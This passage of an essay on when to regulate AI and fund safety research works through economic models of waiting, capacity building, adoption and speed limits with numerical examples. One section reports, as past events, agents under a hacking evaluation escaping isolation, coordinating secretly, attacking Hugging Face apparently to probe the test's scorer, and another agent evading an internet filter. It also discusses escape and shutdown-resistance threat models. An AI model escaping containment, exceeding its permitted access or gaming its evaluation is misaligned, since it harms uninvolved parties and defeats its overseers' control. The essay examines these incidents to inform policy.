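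A regulator that waits will also depend on companies to volunteer some of the evidence unless they are required to report it. Under President Biden, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report the results of their safety tests. Winter and Bullock estimated that the total burden would be about five companies each sending an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

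There is fairly good evidence that early rules are hard to undo. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that governments work hard to agree on a rule and then tend to keep it, even when new evidence suggests changing it. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

But this is also evidence against the premise that later rules will work. A Congress that can't find the time and votes to repeal a bad AI law will have the same trouble passing a good one after a warning. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, says that Congress has failed to keep up with technology, that agencies are overwhelmed too, and that this is unlikely to change. He recommends "soft law", informal arrangements that people can revise quickly. If he is right about Congress, the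 option to legislate later is worth less than Rinehart supposes. Soft law can partly replace legislation, but as Winter and Bullock point out, an industry group can't force a company to follow a voluntary standard.

Rinehart's point about existing law matters most for the losses incurred while waiting. In the worked example with R = 70, starting now costs 12 and waiting costs 15.6. If existing law already prevents half of every loss, starting now costs 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 and waiting costs 0.2 × (8 + 35) = 8.6. Waiting is better whenever existing law prevents more than 36 percent of the losses, so Rinehart could be right even if a late programme works badly.

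A count of documents doesn't show whether existing law prevents much harm, though. Discrimination cases and product recalls deal mostly with familiar harms from products already in use. Winter and Bullock's counterexample is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning. People harmed by a company can sue it, but Winter and Bullock doubt that current liability law makes companies careful enough.

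Of the four kinds of action on AI risk in the worked example, the argument for waiting applies best to binding rules, especially detailed ones that companies must spend heavily to follow. It also applies to a general slowdown. It hardly applies to research, which is easy to stop, and Rinehart's preference for detection is a reason to build testing capacity early. Some binding rules are also exceptions, such as a duty to report test results, which costs little and would leave few expensive changes to reverse if it were repealed.

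### Building the ability to regulate

Winter and Bullock assume that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with this much military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for that oversight takes years. The last assumption separates them from Rinehart. They agree with Rinehart that governments should avoid heavy rules for now, but they think a government that starts hiring experts only once the danger is obvious may be too late to use them.

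Their proposals mostly concern information and staff. Companies would report sensitive findings to a secure government office and publish less sensitive ones, and independent audits would come later. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even when no company has broken a law. Governments would fund testing bodies. They would also set security standards, because holding back a model achieves little if a foreign power has already stolen its weights. A "reserve corps" of private experts could help in an emergency.

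They also want states to keep their power to regulate. A 2025 proposal in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Since Congress rarely passes laws, the proposal could have left the country with neither state nor federal rules on AI. Anyone who wants to wait for more information before regulating should object to such a law, because it would make regulating harder once that information arrived.

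This approach is attractive in the worked example, where a late programme would leave a loss of 70. If the government spends 2 now on staff, testing and legal preparation, a late programme would leave a loss of only 30.

| Plan | Spending now | Loss left by the programme if the danger appears | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the full programme | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Wait without preparing | 0 | 70 | 15.6 |
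| Build capacity, then wait | 2 | 30 | 2 + 0.2 × (8 + 30) = 9.6 |

Building capacity is a hedge here, and it beats both alternatives. I chose the cost of 2 and the late loss of 30 to show how this can happen. If capacity costs 2 but reduces the late loss only to 50, the plan costs 13.6, which is better than waiting unprepared but worse than starting the full programme. At a cost of 2, building capacity is the best plan only if it brings the late loss below 42. If it brings the loss down to 30, it is the best plan as long as it costs less than 4.4.

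In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), the venture investor Tewari finds a similar condition for companies choosing between fully deploying AI, running a small pilot and waiting. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the pilot, because it also makes waiting more valuable. A company can't acquire those skills by waiting for better models, much as a government can't acquire experienced staff by waiting for better evidence.

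The cost of building government capacity is easier to predict than the result. Winter and Bullock report that both the United States and the European Union struggle to fill important AI jobs, partly because private companies can pay many times more. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the equivalent American body gets, but they say governments need new ways to hire as well as more money. A new government may also cancel the work, as happened with the reporting proposal, and the next one would then have to pay for it again.

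Winter and Bullock nevertheless say that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify the cost. In the worked example, a measure that costs 2 and has a 5 percent chance of reducing the late loss from 70 to 30 would not be justified, because it is worth only 0.05 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.4. If every loss were a hundred times larger, the measure would be worth 40, far more than its cost of 2.

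But larger losses also strengthen the case for full action. If the losses in the table are more than 2.2 times as large and the costs stay the same, starting the full programme now is better than building capacity and waiting. So the size of the danger isn't enough to justify Winter and Bullock's middle course. They also need early restrictions to be very costly or likely to fail. They do argue this, saying that AI's benefits could be enormous too and might include preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their case is therefore much stronger against a ban on AI research than against a moderately costly safety rule that would probably work.

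They also consider the opposite worry, that a government with more capacity will use it when it shouldn't. Suppose capacity creates some chance of starting the programme when the danger isn't real. If each needless programme costs 8, capacity remains better than starting now until that chance reaches 37.5 percent. If a needless programme does damage of 30 because it blocks useful products, the limit falls to 10 percent.

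Winter and Bullock would guard against this through oversight by elected politicians. They also leave broader emergency powers off their list, because governments could abuse them. That seems wise, but it weakens the hedge. After a warning, the government might have staff who know what to do but no legal power to do it until Congress passes a law.

### Rules designed to be revised

A government could also regulate early and plan to change the rules as it learns. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from climate policy, recommends this as the default for new technologies. Regulators would periodically review what each rule had achieved and update it. For extreme risks, which might cause harm before the next review, the paper recommends describing the worst cases in advance and planning for them. Because companies may find ways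 around a rule, it advises governments to prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

Adaptive rules weaken the premise that early action is costly to undo. If a review lets the government recover half of the 8 when the danger doesn't appear, the break-even value of R falls to 36, as it did for research with useful findings. The benefit of a promised review depends on how likely somebody is to act on it. If the review has only an even chance of taking place, the break-even value is 44.

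In Tewari's model, a company that can swap in better AI models later has less reason to delay its first system. For the same reason, a rule is easier to adopt early if an agency can update its definitions. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows why legislators may not allow such updates. Earlier versions of the bill used a definition that regulators could update, but the vetoed version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed amount to reassure small companies that the law wouldn't apply to them. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Rinehart says companies want certainty, but providing it can make a law harder to correct.

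The EU's AI Act is more flexible in that regulators can amend many of its details, but the decision to regulate individual models rather than the companies that make them is written into the statute itself. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one with its own legal duties.

*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) supports adaptive rules but lists insufficient oversight as one of their risks. Climate policy is a discouraging precedent for such rules. According to Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast* (2025), the system for governing climate change has evolved for three decades and kept the world's attention, but has not yet shown that it can meaningfully reduce emissions.

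### Will anyone use the option?

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, warn companies that a series of small investments isn't automatically a real option. The owner of a financial option knows what they can buy, at what price and until what date. They can also watch a market price they don't influence. *Real options theory in strategic management* likewise defines an option as the right to take a specified action at a specified cost. "Regulating AI later" is much vaguer, because nobody has specified the rule or its cost, and the government has no deadline for deciding.

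Adner and Levinthal argue that the flexibility comes from being able to abandon a project, and that companies are bad at this. A failed trial never proves that a product can't succeed, because more time or different customers might help, so the people running the project always have an argument for continuing. A government that waits has the same problem, since it can always ask for one more year of evidence. So does a government that builds capacity, because a testing institute that finds nothing can always say that the next model might be different.

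Adner and Levinthal suggest setting criteria and deadlines in advance, but companies that do so may discard useful discoveries they hadn't planned for. When other scholars treated this as a problem of implementation, Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that better management won't remove the trade-off. Governments face the same trade-off in AI policy. A government that promises to act when a model can help make a biological weapon may be slow to respond if the first serious harm is instead a series of attacks on banks.

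The calculations so far assume that the government always starts the programme once the evidence confirms the danger. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise the full loss of 100 occurs. Waiting then costs

0.2 × [q(8 + R) + (1 − q) × 100].

| Plan | Expected cost if the government always acts on the warning | Minimum q for the plan to beat starting now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait; a late programme works as well as an early one (R = 20) | 5.6 | 56% |
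| Build capacity for 2; a late programme leaves a loss of 30 | 9.6 | 81% |
| Wait; a late programme leaves a loss of 70 | 15.6 | None |

Even in the version most favourable to Rinehart, the government must be more likely than not to act on the warning. Winter and Bullock's approach requires more confidence, although capacity is still better than waiting unprepared if q exceeds 25 percent.

There is little good evidence about q. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade, so experts can have the data and still fail to change their minds. They also say that lawmakers haven't seriously considered bills to create a federal testing regime. After waiting in the early 1980s, however, governments did agree to limit chlorofluorocarbons, and Winter and Bullock credit that agreement with reversing the depletion of the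 ozone layer.

This gives only limited support to people who want to start now, because early action must pass the same legislatures with less evidence to support it. Winter and Bullock say that a treaty banning the development of the most advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future, whereas California and New York have already passed laws requiring companies to publish their safety policies.

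One way to raise q is to hold the vote before the emergency. An article in the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, proposes that legislators pass contingent laws now, with different rules taking effect automatically depending on what AI does. Winter and Bullock suggest something similar, which they call "if-then commitments". Such a law needs a measurable trigger, and legislators could still repeal it before it takes effect. But in the worked example, with capacity in place, raising q from 50 to 90 percent reduces the expected cost from 15.8 to about 10.8, a saving more than twice the cost of the capacity.

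## Learning about AI harms by waiting and by deploying

A government that waits for better evidence about AI relies on somebody to produce it. Some evidence comes with time or laboratory study, whether or not more people use the technology, but some comes only when developers build larger systems or people use them. Since 2023 economists have modelled both kinds of evidence, and they disagree about how fast society should adopt AI, largely because they assume the evidence comes from different sources.

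### Waiting for news of a disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, divide the economy into many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage. Some can return to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one for good. Their example is a school system that can't get rid of chatbots after finding that they harm learning.

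Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. The belief then changes over time according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, by the same arithmetic as in Liski and Salanié's model of delayed catastrophes. If that probability starts at 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, 40 years without one lower the probability to about 3 percent.

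A sector should switch to the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − d)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, d is the damage per unit of quality, η is the chance of being stuck, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that the disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by the sector's total future loss if that happens.

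The numerical example in the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, shows how strict this condition can be. The two technologies start out equally good (α = 1), and the old one improves by 2 percent a year. The discount rate is 4 percent, half of the sectors would be stuck after a disaster, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. At the start, the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves a given sector stuck is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half a percent. A sector whose damage equals its output would lose all its net output for good, a loss worth 50 years of current output, so it should wait until the new technology is 25 percent better than the old one.

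For a sector with damage of five, no improvement in quality is enough to justify adopting the new technology at first. If the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the probability of disaster has to fall below 14 percent before adoption can be worthwhile. The best path is therefore gradual, with the safest sectors switching first and the others following as years without a disaster lower the estimated probability of one. If every sector switched at once, many would be unable to switch back if a disaster occurred.

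One might expect a faster-growing technology to deserve faster adoption. The formula gives these results for the two growth rates in the example:

| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Share of sectors after 30 years | All sectors adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | 29% | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | 14% | Year 59 |

Faster growth brings the first adoption forward, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. But it delays adoption in the more dangerous sectors by many years, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, as it would if better language models wrote more convincing disinformation. With a discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the present value is 500.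 With this faster growth, the sector with damage of five adopts only once the probability of disaster falls below 2 percent, instead of 14 percent. The benefits also grow faster, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them, whereas a sector that gets stuck with the technology suffers the damage permanently.

This result depends on damage growing with capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman repeat the exercise with constant damage. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, and all sectors adopt much sooner. They consider growing damage more realistic for AI, which is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation. However, better AI may also improve defences against both, which the model leaves out.

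The delay of 40 to 60 years is also specific to this example. Part of it occurs because the new technology starts with no advantage and is still only 6 percent better after ten years of the slower growth. If the new technology were twice as good as the old one from the start, about a quarter of the sectors would adopt it immediately under the same formula. The example is therefore weaker evidence for how long to wait for AI than for the claim that some sectors should wait much longer than others.

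Private companies adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore would correct this. At the start of the 2.6 percent example, a sector whose companies ignore damage of two would owe about 71 percent of its output in tax. If the government can't set a different tax for each sector, it can do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the probability of disaster has fallen.

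The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from the prospect of learning and the chance of being stuck with the technology, much like the quasi-option value of leaving the valley untouched. But the planner learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They add that early adoption may speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work.

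### Adopting in order to learn

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who can learn whether AI is harmful only through its use. The planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit of b per period. With probability μ, AI is harmful, and full adoption also does damage of d per period, where d is greater than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of the economy that adopted it, so only full adoption is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

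Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the planner weights the second period by δ = 0.9. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 1/4. Gans calls a planner optimistic if their estimate of that chance is below 1/4 and pessimistic if it is above.

First take the case in which the economy can drop AI after the first period. The planner who adopts fully gets

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

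With a 30 percent chance of harm, adopting AI everywhere is worth 1 − 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.43. The planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but then knows whether AI is harmful and continues only if it isn't. Staying out is worth 0, so a planner who would otherwise reject AI should adopt it everywhere to learn.

A small trial can't change this planner's decision. If adoption is below about 22 percent, seeing no bad news isn't enough to bring the planner's probability below 25 percent. A trial has to cover about 30 percent of the economy to be better than staying out.

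Setting the payoff to zero gives the highest chance of harm at which adopting to learn is worthwhile:

μ = (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 39 percent here.

The January 2024 manuscript has d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61 percent. That can't be right, because the payoff is already negative, at −0.55, at 50 percent.

Now suppose that whoever adopts AI in the first period has to keep it. If AI proves harmful, the early adopters suffer the damage twice. Let x be the share that adopts in the first period, and suppose that everyone adopts in the second unless bad news arrives. The payoff is

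(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first term is the expected value of adoption without learning. The second is the value of learning, and it is zero both when nobody adopts early and when everybody does. If nobody adopts, there is no evidence, and if everybody does, it is too late to use the evidence. The payoff is highest at

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)).

When the chance of harm is 20 percent, x is 1/2 + 0.2/1.08, or about 0.69, so the planner holds back 31 percent of the economy. This raises the expected payoff from 0.38 to 0.43. The planner would adopt fully if adoption were reversible or if there were no prospect of learning.

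When the chance of harm is 30 percent, x is about 0.38 and the payoff is −0.07, so staying out is better. The payoff is zero when the chance of harm is about 28.6 percent. These figures come from the manuscript's payoff expressions, and its formulas give different results. They put the zero-payoff limit at 32.9 percent, and they give an x of 0.94 instead of 0.69 when the chance of harm is 20 percent. Anyone who needs the formulas should check them against the published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), which has the same general argument.

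Gans summarises how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period, compared with a planner who will never learn:

| Where the evidence comes from | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| The laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The lower right cell corresponds to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions. In the cell above it, the pessimist adopts faster even though adoption is permanent, which may seem reckless. With a 27 percent chance of harm, a planner who will never learn stays out, but one who can learn from use should have about 45 percent of the economy adopt, for an expected gain of 0.07. In this example, learning from use leads a planner to adopt instead of staying out only when the chance of harm is between 25 and 28.6 percent.

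The table gives directions but not amounts, which matter when a government can choose between kinds of evidence. Suppose a laboratory could find half of all harms in one period without anyone using AI. The best policy and its value would then be as follows.

| Evidence | 20% chance of harm | 30% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Adopt fully: 0.38 | Stay out: 0 |
| From use, reversible | Adopt fully: 0.92 | Adopt fully: 0.43 |
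| From use, irreversible | Adopt 69%: 0.43 | Stay out: 0 |
| From the laboratory, reversible | Adopt fully: 0.65 | Wait one period: 0.225 |
| From the laboratory, irreversible | Wait one period: 0.45 | Wait one period: 0.225 |

How good the laboratory has to be depends on whether people could stop using AI. If adoption is irreversible, even this mediocre laboratory is better than learning from use. When the chance of harm is 20 percent, the laboratory has to find about 47 percent of harms to be better. If adoption is reversible and the chance of harm is 30 percent, it has to find about 75 percent.

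Gans doubts that laboratories can find many of the harms people worry about. Laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way in use, such as building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not whether students will stop learning to write or find better ways to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it. If they can't, the choice is between going ahead and staying out, and only someone who is very worried should stay out.

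AI use is "reversible" here only in the sense that the planner can stop it, because the damage of the first period can't be undone. The payoff of 0.43 combines a 70 percent chance of gaining 1.9 with a 30 percent chance of losing 3. If the damage were more than about 5.4 instead of 4, the experiment would no longer be worth it. Being able to stop is therefore a reason to experiment only if the harm done before stopping is tolerable. Gans leaves existential risks to other work and applies the argument to harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity.

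### Testing on a few people first

The planner in Gans's model learns in proportion to use, so that a trial on 1 percent of the economy has a 1 percent chance of finding the harm. Most product tests do much better than that. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study beta testing, in which a developer releases a system to a limited group of users before deciding on a general release. If m people take part, the chance of getting useful information is

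(m/κ)^a, with a < 1,

where κ is the number of participants that guarantees it. Suppose κ is 10,000 and a is one half. Then 100 users give a 10 percent chance and 2,500 give a 50 percent chance, so the first few users are by far the most informative.

A limited trial can change the answer in Gans's example. With irreversible adoption and a 30 percent chance of harm, the planner had to decide against adopting. If a trial on a quarter of the economy has an even chance of finding the harm, it is worth 0.07, although its participants can never switch back. A trial on 1 percent of the economy with the same chance of finding the harm is worth about 0.22, nearly as much as laboratory study. A beta test lies between deployment and laboratory study, and it comes closer to laboratory study the fewer participants it needs.

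Guerreiro and colleagues also ask who should decide on the test. Economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. But developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer who is sure that a system is harmless will release it, because they expect to pay almost nothing under a tax on actual harm. The regulator can't correct the tax for this optimism because it can't observe what developers believe.

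Guerreiro and colleagues propose a policy in two stages. The regulator first either allows the release or requires a beta test. After the test, it decides whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must withdraw it. In the model, this achieves the best outcome for society whatever the developer believes, because the developer no longer makes the decision. Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try out products on a limited number of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since copied it. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave only a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview to learn about its risks.

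The policy needs a regulator that can judge the results, which is difficult when harm appears slowly. In the model, the harm observed during the test equals the long-run harm plus random noise, so a test can mislead but does not systematically miss slow harms. But a six-month trial of an AI tutor might miss an effect that takes five years to develop, however many pupils take part. Beta testing also exposes people who never agreed to it, because in the model each user imposes some harm on everyone else, including those outside the test.

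### A speed limit

In practice, people learn by waiting and by deploying at the same time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both in one model. In each period, a company chooses a technology level, which can represent the extent of development or deployment. Raising the level and letting time pass at the same level both produce information. Some evidence may require both a higher level and more time, such as a side effect that appears only when many people have used a product for several years.

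The technology is either beneficial or dangerous. The regulator and the company start with the same belief about which it is, but the company may learn more later. The company may also care less than society about harm, or gain more than society does from success. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. That path sets the cap for each period. The company can go up to the cap without paying anything but may never exceed it. As evidence arrives, the regulator revises how much the cap rises next.

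Gans's irreversible case gives a rough illustration. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the cap on adoption is 0.69 in the first period, then rises to 1 unless bad news arrives. Suppose the company bears damage of only 2 instead of 4. Without the cap, it would adopt fully in the first period, and society's expected payoff would be 0.38. The cap raises that payoff to 0.43. If the company privately learns that the product is harmful, it stops by itself, because it would lose money too. If it privately learns that the product is safe, it still has to obey the cap, so society loses some of the first-period benefit.

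Their first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the company learns and however its preferences differ from society's within the model. The worst case is a company that knows no more than the regulator, and the cap then produces the path the regulator wanted anyway. If a better-informed company goes more slowly than the cap allows, this can only help, because a company willing to take more risks than society would like slows down only when it has found a reason for caution. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so another rule might do better on average if the regulator knew more about the company.

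The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep its promise. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both has this guarantee and never gives a later regulator reason to replace it. Companies therefore can't gain by pausing in the hope of getting softer rules. This matters for AI because the governments in the previous section often failed to follow through on their plans. But the theorem assumes a regulator that does what is best for society, so it offers no protection against one that gives in to lobbying.

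Both theorems assume that the technology level can never fall. That assumption fits published weights and scientific knowledge better than it fits a system that runs only on the developer's own computers. If adoption is partly reversible, a cap calculated as if it were irreversible may be too strict, since Gans's planner should adopt faster when it can reverse course.

The model also covers only companies that lose something when the technology is dangerous. A company that would profit even from a disaster wouldn't stop when it privately learned of the danger. The theorems don't determine how high the cap should be. To calculate it, the regulator still needs a probability of danger and an estimate of how quickly evidence will arrive.

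Slowing down can also give people time to make a dangerous technology safer, for example through safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if making the technology safer becomes harder as it advances. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

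### The Hugging Face breach

A few weeks later, from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills at the time.

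METR published the results of its own brief investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

OpenAI responded to the evidence by pausing part of its training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its September account, *Path to Astra*. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated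 Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

The breach does not fit neatly into any of Gans's four cases, because the evidence came from a test that harmed an uninvolved company. In his model, the only drawback of laboratory learning is the time it takes. With a 30 percent chance of harm, the laboratory in the example was worth 0.225. If testing a dangerous system does harm of h to outsiders, the expected harm is 0.3h, and the test is worthwhile only if h is below 0.75, less than a fifth of the damage from one period of full adoption. Testing dangerous systems is still a good idea in this example, provided that the laboratory contains most of the harm.

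Acemoglu and Lensman were right that people can learn about a danger without wide adoption. But in their model only the sectors that use the technology suffer, so a society that adopts nothing is safe while it waits. Hugging Face was not safe while OpenAI was testing, so a government that delays the release of AI systems but lets developers continue to build and test them does not stop all the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo's technology level can include development, so a cap on it could cover internal tests as well as products.

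OpenAI's pauses looked somewhat like an adaptive speed limit, since the company stopped, assessed the situation and then continued. However, OpenAI set the limit itself, while the cap in the model is meant to restrain a company that takes more risks than society would like. Some of the harm also fell on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had less reason to count that harm than its own losses. Developers in Guerreiro and colleagues' model likewise don't take full account of the harm to people outside the test. Requiring proof, before a hacking test begins, that the agents can't get out would apply Guerreiro and colleagues' two stages to the test itself.

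### What a survivable failure reveals

People noticed the breach, stopped it and learned from it, but that does not show that the risk is low. In Acemoglu and Lensman's belief equation, only the disaster itself can raise the probability of disaster, so a year with a serious breach lowers it from 20 to about 19 percent, exactly as a quiet year would. Real planners should also treat near misses as evidence of danger, as a driver would after narrowly avoiding three collisions in a week.

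A near miss, meaning an escape that people recover from, makes escapes look more common but each one easier to survive. Suppose people's initial beliefs carry as much weight as having seen one escape in ten years and one unrecoverable case in ten escapes. They then put the probability of an unrecoverable escape at about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent a year. If there is one escape the next year and people recover from it, their beliefs now match a record of two escapes in eleven years and one unrecoverable case in eleven escapes. The estimate rises to 2/11 × 1/11, or about 1.7 percent a year.

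If there are 20 escapes in the next ten years instead, all of them survivable, people will have seen 21 escapes in 20 years and one unrecoverable case in 30. Each escape now looks only a third as dangerous as before, but the estimated risk has risen to about 3.5 percent a year. The people who handle these incidents may well feel more confident after each one while the overall danger grows. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of escapes would be unrecoverable.)

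Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe a related problem that they call weak optimism. When the harms of a technology are rare and extreme, a company that sees no disaster slowly becomes more confident. The absence of disaster is only weak evidence of safety, but it is enough for a company that bears little of the harm to continue when society, with the same evidence, would want it to stop. They show that without a hard limit, this can turn a small difference in attitudes to risk into very large losses.

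We can learn most from the breach about the early steps that a survivable failure and an unrecoverable one might share. Agents got out of a test environment, worked together without authorisation, and attacked a target outside their task. If METR is right about their goal, they were trying to learn how a test was scored, so a worse escape would not require agents that are hostile to people. OpenAI can fix the particular weaknesses it finds, but the September incident suggests that it had not fixed the general one. That incident, in which a single agent contacted a chatbot, did far less harm than the attack by 700 agents on a company.

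The breach provides much less evidence about the later steps, such as whether agents could keep running after their developer tried to shut them down. Those steps may become easier as systems improve. If they do, the share of escapes that people survived in 2026 will be a poor guide to the share in 2028. More incidents of the same kind won't settle this either, because people can't use what they learn from a failure they can't recover from.

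Response times are easier to measure. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The delay was survivable because of what these agents did during it. A developer can practise responding faster by releasing harmless test agents inside its own network and timing how long its staff take to find and stop them.

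## When to spend on AI safety research

The adoption models were about how fast people should start using AI. The timing of safety research is a different problem, because research can begin before the dangerous system exists and its results can last. A company that learns how to catch escaped agents this year will still know how next year. Research builds a stock of knowledge, and its timing should be judged by how much useful knowledge people have when they need it.

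Spending early on safety research leaves more time to turn the results into working protections, but the research has to be done before anyone has seen the systems it is meant for, and some of the results won't apply to them. Returns also diminish, since the tenth team on a problem usually adds less than the first.

### Early work and late work

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord described the main considerations. His reason for delaying work is "nearsightedness", meaning that distant dangers are hard to make out. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

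Ord also gives reasons for working early. If a growing effort is heading the wrong way, correcting it early saves more work. Lasting improvements in skills or organisation help for longer if they are made early. Early work can also lead to more work, and he thinks an hour spent on this could produce a hundred hours later. Some research also has stages that must follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord is least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

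He concludes that people should build general resources first and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He thinks specific research in 2014 could easily have been worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while recruiting or correcting course could have been worth ten times as much. He makes an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is credible or earns the subject academic respect. One commenter on the essay adds that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

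Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He recommended preparing for about a decade before shifting towards specific research. That decade ended in 2024, so anyone who accepts his whole argument now has a reason to favour direct work.

### Two possible arrival dates

What should people do if AI might arrive much sooner than they expect? Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, points out that many people will have the chance to prepare for a late arrival, but only people working now can prepare for an early one. He compares the value of a little extra work on each case, which is proportional to

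p × n / r.

Here p is the probability of that arrival date, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total relevant work done by then.

Dividing by r reflects ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose the problem is equally likely to need 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years. Going from 10 to 100 then raises the chance of success as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the first step adds 90 researcher-years and the second adds 9,000.

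For example, suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 5 years and will otherwise arrive in 25, and that the two cases need different preparations. Other people will do 20 units of work for the early date and 200 for the late one. If today's work is equally relevant to both, an extra unit is worth 0.2/20 = 0.01 for the early date and 0.8/200 = 0.004 for the late one. A funder should start with the early date, although it is only a quarter as likely.

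This advantage shrinks as the work accumulates. After 30 extra units, the total for the early date is 50, and 0.2/50 is also 0.004. From then on the funder should spend in proportion to the probabilities, with four units for the late date for each unit for the early one. If today's work were only half as relevant to the late date, the first 80 units should go to the early date before the split begins. (Cotton-Barratt compares only the next unit of work, but this split follows from his formula.)

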